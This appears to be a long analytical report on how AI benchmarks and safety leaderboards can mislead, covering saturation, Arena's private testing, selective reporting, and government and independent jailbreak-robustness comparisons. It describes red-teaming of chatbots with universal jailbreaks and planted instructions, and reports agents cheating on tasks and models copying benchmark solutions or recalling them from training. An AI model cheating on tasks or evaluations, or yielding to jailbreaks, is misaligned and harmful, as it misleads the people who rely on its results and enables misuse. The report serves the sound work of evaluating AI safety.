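The evidence on age is weaker than some of the paper's wording suggests. Akhtar and colleagues write that age strongly predicts saturation, but they also report that the simple trend is not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. If each group contained about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of that difference would be roughly 16 points, larger than the difference itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls the trend suggestive. The regression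 may have detected an effect that other factors mask in the simple comparison, but it used only 60 benchmarks to separate about ten factors. Following the same benchmarks over several years would be a better test.

### Saturation and stagnation in a robustness comparison

As scores approach 100%, the gap between two models in percentage points can shrink even if the ratio of their error rates stays the same. Suppose model A misreads 10% of blurred road signs and model B misreads 20%, and their successors misread 1% and 2%. The new B still makes twice as many mistakes as the new A, but the gap has fallen from 10 points to 1, so B's developer could claim to have almost caught up. On a test of 1,000 signs, the original gap would be far too large to be due to chance, while the new one would be within the usual margin of error for two separate samples.

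A saturated test can also hide large differences that show up on other tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists Sarvam-105B at 98.6% on MATH-500, which would put it third among the leaders that Akhtar and colleagues recorded. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%.

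Effective robustness also depends on each model's measured standard accuracy, which can be off by enough to matter. Suppose a shift divides every standard model's odds of being right by 20. The baseline then predicts 71% accuracy under shift for a model with 98% standard accuracy, and 83% for one with 99%. On a standard test of 500 questions, that one-point difference is five questions, which is well within the margin of error. A model's effective robustness could therefore rise or fall by 12 points because of five questions that don't test performance under the shift.

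Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant when its top models are statistically alike but score well below the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an *S* of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%. The index cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it measures only how close together the scores are, and the researchers take the best score so far as the ceiling. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated.

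Whether a test is saturated or stagnant matters to anyone choosing a robust system. If two models both read 99% of foggy road signs, either may be good enough, and telling them apart requires a test with thicker fog. If both read 60%, probably neither is good enough. They may also fail on different signs, a difference that would show up in the results for individual signs but not in the overall scores. A stagnant test can become informative again when a better kind of model arrives, but scores on a saturated test have little room to improve.

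### A plateau caused by the test

Scores can also level off because the test is faulty, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, models try to fix 500 real software problems, and automatic tests check their code. OpenAI, which released it in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions, for example because the code did not use a function name that the task had never mentioned.

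That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could never pass them without cheating, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best score of 81%. The benchmark may therefore have been close to saturation when progress seemed to have stalled.

Some models could get past that ceiling by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. A lead on the benchmark might therefore reflect what a model had seen in training.

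OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

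### Why the best of several results is too high

A developer can also gain an advantage by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5σ above the true score, compared with 0.6σ for two versions and 2.2σ for 50. This is a selection effect, because each measurement is unbiased but the developer publishes only the highest. If the developer tested the chosen version again, its expected score would be the true score.

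The versions usually differ in quality too, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has one of 6.3 points, the best of ten will score about 32 points above the average version. About 29 of these points reflect a better model, and the other 3 are luck.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Much of the argument about private testing concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, ignoring ties.

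In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models without having to publish the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

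To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that submits its best version. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing ten versions, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. Both gains depend on how much the versions differ in quality. The standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 65 points for ten versions to produce a gain of 100, and about 27 points for 20 versions to produce a gain of 50.

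The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, since the margins of error were about 20 points each way. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Choosing between versions can therefore move a developer several places up the ranking, but one pair of each kind is too few to estimate the usual gain.

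LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by only about 11 points. Singh and colleagues calculate about 18 points for the same case, but their formula overstates the maximum for so few versions. The exact value under their assumptions is about 14, so the two sides nearly agree about the effect of luck.

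Arena's operators and their critics disagree about whether real differences between versions should count as distortion. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument if the developer releases the winning version, since users then get the better model. It is less convincing if the ranking is meant to show which company builds better models, because one company may have entered the best of 27 versions while another entered the only version it had. The winning version may also be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

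Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry was a different model from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was a version customised for human preference. The operators then added the publicly available version separately.

### Unequal data and removed models

Developers whose models appear in more battles see more users' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. One Google model took part in 34% of the sampled battles on its busiest recorded day, while the highest figure for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was 3.4%.

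Such data is useful partly because users repeat themselves. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the leaderboard.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
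|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score, a measure of knowledge, did not improve. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge and is not the live leaderboard. The experiment therefore shows that such data helps with requests of this kind, but not how many points it adds to an Arena score.

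Removing older models could also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the operators' code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model compares two models through common opponents, which works only if the kinds of requests stay similar. But non-English requests rose from 24% to 44% of the total between April 2023 and January 2025. A model good at other languages might have gained from this change, but a retired model's score is still based on the earlier requests. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

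### What the operators changed

The rules have since become stricter in some respects. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model tested anonymously gets a preliminary score until it has collected enough new votes after its release. New votes reduce the effect of luck in the earlier ones. If a model was chosen for its score over 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will roughly halve the amount by which luck inflated that score, provided old and new votes count equally.

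Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. To have a score published before a model is generally available, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. These rules address luck, hidden removals and cases like Llama 4's.

Developers may still test several versions privately, with no fixed limit on the number, and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for every score to be published. Developers can therefore still gain an advantage by choosing among many real variants, though the operators do not regard this as a fault.

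### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A developer can make a similar choice about which benchmarks to include when it announces a model. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies across ten benchmarks with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer that reports only the five benchmarks where its model compares best can expect an average lead of about 1.5 points, and has a 62% chance of leading on all five. Adding more questions to each benchmark would not remove this advantage, because the leads on individual benchmarks can reflect real differences between the models.

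Some announcements use benchmarks that nobody outside the company can check. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for the company's previous model. The announcement gave no results for competitors and did not describe how OpenAI had built or checked the test. Anthropic likewise compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own earlier model on an internal test. These comparisons may well be accurate, but they don't show whether either model outperforms its rivals.

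A missing score is hard to interpret. Agarwal and Jain found no published MMLU or MATH-500 scores for the four leading models in their review, and attribute this to saturation. They also list other possible reasons, such as the developer never having run the test. Dropping a saturated benchmark is sensible, but outsiders may not be able to distinguish it from hiding a poor result. A reader can at least check whether the developer's previous announcement included the benchmark and whether rivals' scores on it are already close to the ceiling.

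### How far this applies to robustness leaderboards

Most of this evidence comes from tests of capability or user preference. Only a few of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study, such as ANLI, relate to robustness or safety, and the study gives no separate saturation rate for them. Nobody has shown that half of all robustness benchmarks are saturated, though some no longer distinguish between models. For example, nearly all ordinary image classifiers fail AutoAttack, so their scores cluster near the bottom of the scale rather than the top.

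The studies of private testing and missing scores did not cover robustness leaderboards, and Agarwal and Jain excluded safety. Ulurmak and Kurban report that developers test safety with different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. These differences let developers choose favourable results, but don't show that they do.

Picking the best of several results exaggerates robustness on any noisy test, however, and the effect is larger when the test is small. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe versions of a chatbot, and an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on each of AdvBench's 520 requests. The version with the lowest measured attack success rate would show about 8% on average. The effect is smaller on RobustBench, which tests CIFAR-10 models on 10,000 pictures. At a robust accuracy of 60%, picking the best of ten equal models would add at most about 0.75 percentage points on average.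 RobustBench re-tests each model independently, which removes the advantage of a weak attack, but it does not remove this smaller advantage if the developer chose the model by its result on the same pictures.

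## Comparisons of deployed models by independent evaluators and governments

### The cost of breaking four chatbots

Developers have usually described their safeguards by comparing a new model with its predecessor, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research non-profit FAR.AI. This comparison shows whether a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with competitors' models. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI therefore ran the same tests on leading models from four developers.

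Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests for *AI Security Leaderboard*, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject, because an attacker could then reuse it. They tried 1,000 jailbreaks that software had put together at random, mostly from publicly known components, and 500 that an experienced tester had designed.

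| | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random set, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert set. An expert would therefore notice less difference between the two models than a beginner would.

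A cost in dollars is easy to understand, but it may depend on more than the safeguards. If it includes what the developer charges for each query, the developer could raise the price to make its model look harder to break. The estimates also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues treat the estimates as a measure of relative difficulty for other attackers, not as an absolute price.

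The results also show that a comparison with a predecessor can mislead if it covers only one subject. The expert set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. The developer could truthfully have announced an improvement in biology, but in the other four subjects the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

### Why $14,000 is a lower bound and the standard a floor

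FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate the average cost of finding one and could only estimate how rare they must be. After 1,000 random attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the share that work is about 0.3%, by the same rule that Kaur applied to clean test results. An attacker searching at random would then need at least about 330 attempts per success. Multiplying that number by the cost of one attempt gives a minimum cost of finding a jailbreak, but the true cost could be far higher. FAR.AI's own calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.

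The minimum depends on how long the testers searched. If they had tried 10,000 random jailbreaks without success, the minimum would have been about ten times as high, although the models would have been no safer. It therefore can't show which of the two models is more robust.

It is also a minimum only for this search method. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at that scale, but note that these can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Someone with a better method might spend less than $14,000, and the gap between the two pairs of models might be smaller.

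The automatic judge could also have missed some universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 responses and found that the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe responses and missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would be recorded as working on 76%, barely enough to count as universal, and one that worked on 95% would be recorded as working on 73% and would not count. But these errors can hardly explain the gap between the two pairs, since attacks on earlier Claude and GPT models had rarely succeeded.

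Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, built from defences that some developers already use. A model that falls below the standard fails against attacks that competitors already know how to stop. FAR.AI describes the standard as a deliberate floor, and warns that the leaderboard too is "not a clean bill of health". A model that meets the standard has resisted a sample of attacks in a few subjects, and may still fail against others.

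This floor is partly a comparison with other models, because it is based on what the better developers already do rather than on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. If every developer's defences were poor, a standard set this way would be poor too. But it has a practical advantage over an ideal level of security, because nobody can object that it is technically impossible to meet.

FAR.AI argues that safety overall depends heavily on the weakest leading model, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. By that reasoning, the most important figure in the table is $58. The leaderboard may understate the problem because it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

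### Refusals and useful answers in one score

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that covers both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. It combines five tests, including one of the company's own that checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. Another, Scale AI's FORTRESS, pairs each attack prompt with a harmless counterpart. Artificial Analysis developed the index's list of risks with partners that include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also make models. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias.

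The index is a weighted mean that gives more weight to refusals, because a few harmful answers might otherwise count too little. Two models that behave very differently can still tie. In the invented example below, the index is an ordinary weighted average, and each of the last three columns uses a different weight for refusals relative to answers.

| | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Equal weights | Refusals count double | Refusals count triple |
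|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 99 | 70 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 91.8 |
| Helpful model | 90 | 88 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.5 |

The two models tie if refusing a harmless request counts twice as much as answering a harmful one. But the more helpful model answers ten times as many harmful requests, and the more cautious one refuses two and a half times as many harmless ones. A small change in the weight would put one or the other ahead. Neither a company that runs a public chatbot for teenagers nor one that sells software to chemists should treat the models as interchangeable.

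An ordinary average can also favor a useless model. With refusals of harmful requests counted double, a model that refused everything would score 67, while a model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones would score 65. A harmonic mean would avoid this because it is zero if either rate is zero. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, so readers can see one component of the combined score.

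### Separate results, and the system as its own reference

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports each of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* separately, with no combined score. It had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. A buyer who worries about chemical weapons can read that result without accepting someone else's weights, but a buyer who cares about several results has to decide how to weight them.

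Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents anyone outside the company from checking the items for errors. By reading the requests used in an earlier study, Chouldechova and colleagues discovered that many of the "harmful" ones were not harmful.

The companies that compare models also measure different things. Gray Swan's figure for chemical and biological safeguards is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whereas FAR.AI looks for jailbreaks that work on most requests. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks on each of two models. On model X, each jailbreak works on 6% of requests. On model Y, two jailbreaks work on every request and the other 98 on none. Y would be more robust by Gray Swan's measure, because 2% of attempts succeed compared with 6% on X, but less robust by FAR.AI's, because it has two universal jailbreaks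 and X has none.

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, by the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, defines a system's "Resilience Gap" as its safety score under ordinary requests minus its score under attack. The same automatic judge scores both. In a draft version of the test, the gap averaged 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. Comparing each system with itself, using the same judge, removes many of the differences that make comparisons between studies unreliable.

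Like the relative mCE, however, the gap can make a poor system look good, so readers need both scores beside it.

A poor baseline test would also distort the gap. For text models, MLCommons uses its AILuminate benchmark as the baseline. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists that test's limits, including artificial single prompts, no sustained conversations, and substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the judge's errors. The difference between two uncertain scores can be less certain than either score.

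### Whether the rankings agree

Three models that Gray Swan tested in November 2026 also ranked in the top three on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of reliability on easy questions. Lower figures are better on Gray Swan's benchmarks. "Cheating" is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task.

| Gray Swan's results (%) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
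|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

The three models rank in the same order in all three columns and on the exam. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so four unrelated tests would rarely agree like this by chance. But two of the models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so the three are not fully independent cases. Studies of many more models found that safety benchmarks often disagree.

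A ranking omits the size of the differences between models, which varies even where the order does not. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for biological misuse, four times for chemical misuse and ten times for cheating.

FAR.AI tested earlier models than Gray Swan did, so their results can be compared only by developer. In both sets of results, OpenAI's models resisted attack better than Google's. This pattern is weak evidence about any particular new model, because a developer can improve or weaken its safeguards between versions.

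### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American reference models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, the same model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

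The two jailbreak rates are more informative than the ratio of 12 for planted instructions, which could mean 60% against 5% or 1.2% against 0.1%. A company deciding whether to use an agent would view those cases very differently. The 86-point gap between the jailbreak rates leaves little doubt that R1-0528 was much easier to misuse in this test.

CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for both comparisons, which made the gap smaller than it might have been, but its choice of American models could have widened the gap. Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk, notes that the four did not include xAI's Grok. Assuming the 8% is an average over the four, a fifth American model that complied with 60% of the requests would have raised it to about 18%, and DeepSeek's rate would have been 5 times the American average instead of 12. Grok 4.5's poor result in FAR.AI's test shows that this could happen, though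 that was a later model and a different test. The comparison supports a conclusion about DeepSeek and these four models, but not about American models in general.

The choice of reference model also affected cost comparisons. CAISI said that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, the cheaper of OpenAI's two GPT-5 models in the test. In a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's stated rule for choosing the reference excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text. This time CAISI found that the DeepSeek model cost less than others of similar capability.

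CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. DeepSeek's own report showed the model competing with the leading American models on a range of benchmarks, but CAISI found it weaker on some tests that the report did not include. These results concern capability and cost, not robustness, but committing to the tests in advance would also prevent selective reporting in a robustness comparison.

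The political setting is another reason to read the summaries carefully. The Commerce Secretary introduced the first report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. An agency with that task has an interest in the outcome, much as a developer does. However, outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and check the results, and the agency's later reports were not always unfavourable to Chinese developers.

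In 2026, CAISI described the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as mixed. They blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American reference models and allowed help with developing cyberattacks. But the model seemed potentially more robust against jailbreaks and planted instructions than other open-weight Chinese models the agency had tested, so a single rank would have hidden how its safeguards varied.

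The language of a test can matter as much as its subject. CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a comparison in English alone would have missed the difference.

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a July 2026 test, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the study did not name. The low score makes Kimi K3 less useful to an attacker, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the model refuses to help. According to TechInformed, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the evaluation.

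The estimate for Kimi K3 was also less certain than those for the other models, because CAISI based it on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and the others on more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. But the largest difference would remain even with a wide margin of error. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. For a model with no successes in 41 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its success rate on similar tasks is about 7%.

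### A full service against a bare model

Many developers surround a model with safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. An attacker using the developer's service has to get past both the model's own safeguards and the classifiers, but one who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any classifiers. Testers therefore have to decide whether to compare models with or without them.

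Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models on the developers' own services and open-weight models without classifiers. This difference can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, a proprietary model fails on 20% of attacks, but the service fails on only 2% because a classifier catches nine in ten of the failures. An open-weight model fails on 10%. The service fails one-fifth as often as the open-weight model, although its underlying model fails twice as often. If the same classifier also caught nine in ten of the open-weight model's failures, that model would fail on 1%.

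Artificial Analysis defends its choice as a simulation of what a motivated attacker could do. This is a good argument about misuse, because an attacker who can remove a classifier will do so. It is less relevant to a bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own classifier and wants to know how safe its customers will be. Mistral, a French developer, made a similar objection to a different safety assessment, saying in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the assessment penalises open-weight models and that businesses can build the controls they need around Mistral's.

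Testers may have good reason to remove safeguards when measuring capability, because a refusal could look like a lack of skill. TechInformed reports that the American proprietary models in the Kimi K3 comparison ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. But the results then apply to a version that the public cannot use, and a reader who wants to know how much help an ordinary user could get needs a second test with the safeguards on.

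The DeepSeek comparison probably tested some models on their own and others through their developers' services. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* states that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. CAISI can have done this only for the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since outsiders cannot download GPT-5 or Opus 4. Classifiers on the American services might therefore explain part of the gap in robustness.

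They probably do not explain most of it. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests under jailbreaks. If that range covers all four models, it includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model that ran without a developer's service around it. Its rate would then be at most 12%, far below DeepSeek's. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss, since both are open-weight, gives better evidence about the models themselves than comparing it with the average of all four American models.

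Other recent tests also found open-weight models less safe overall. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that they fared worst in a comparison of leading models acting as agents. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models with 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every leading proprietary model did so less than 16% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from the models themselves without testing the proprietary models separately from the services around them.

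Arena avoided the problem in its first safety leaderboard for agents, in December 2026, by testing only open-weight models. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request to 15 models five times, in an environment without internet access. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. Rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from a Chinese developer. Open-weight models therefore differ so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them.

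On average, the models carried out 28.8% of the requests at least once in five runs, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash carried out 68.3%. If it had been equally likely to carry out every request in every run, that figure would have been about 95%, so it must have been much more likely to carry out some requests than others.

Arena's test also shows why a judge has to check an agent's actions as well as its words. In 29.5% of cases, the model took a step towards the task before refusing. A judge that read only the final message would have counted these as clean refusals. Arena describes the leaderboard as a preview and plans to test proprietary models by the same method, which will raise the question of classifiers again.

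Comparisons of services also go out of date more easily than comparisons of downloaded models, because a developer can change a service without telling its users. Frequent small tests could help detect such changes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that about ten well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. It also reports that the same method can reveal when a developer has replaced the model behind a service.

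### Europe's rule for models "similarly safe or safer"

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model does not have to publish summaries or obtain the evaluation by outside experts that the code otherwise expects.

The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, sets conditions for the reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. There must also be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

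The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on suitable quick benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, is likely to increase the risk.

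The developer makes this comparison separately for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons. Progress on one risk therefore cannot make up for a decline on another, as it could in a combined score.

The rule is meant to avoid redundant testing, which is sensible. If a developer has thoroughly tested a large model and then releases a smaller, less capable version, repeating every test would take a lot of work and probably reveal little. That effort could go into testing models that present new dangers.

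A comparison can be accurate and still give false reassurance. Suppose a developer tested its reference model with weak attacks that succeeded 2% of the time, but a skilled attacker would have succeeded 30% of the time. If the new model is equally easy to break, the developer can correctly conclude that it is no less safe than the reference, even though a skilled attacker would often break both. Models released before July 2025 are a particular concern because they can serve as references without having gone through the code's full assessment.

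The benchmark condition works badly if the test is saturated. If the reference model already scores 98% on questions about dangerous biology, a far more capable successor can also score 98%, and the developer would need another way to detect the difference.

Safeguards depend heavily on the third condition, which covers only known differences. A new version may resist attacks less well without its developer realising, and an outside evaluation is one of the most likely ways to find out. The exemption removes that evaluation when the developer believes nothing has changed.

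The need to know the reference model well also favours comparisons with a developer's own earlier models, because few developers know enough about their competitors' models. FAR.AI criticised this kind of comparison for leaving out both competitors and any common standard.

Small losses could add up if each accepted model served as the reference for the next. If each model scored one point lower than the last, the tenth successor would be ten points worse than the original, though no single decline looked important. The code limits this by requiring newer reference models to complete the full assessment. If a model loses its status as a safe reference, for instance because new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or take on the full duties. That protection works only if someone keeps testing the reference model after its successor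 has replaced it.
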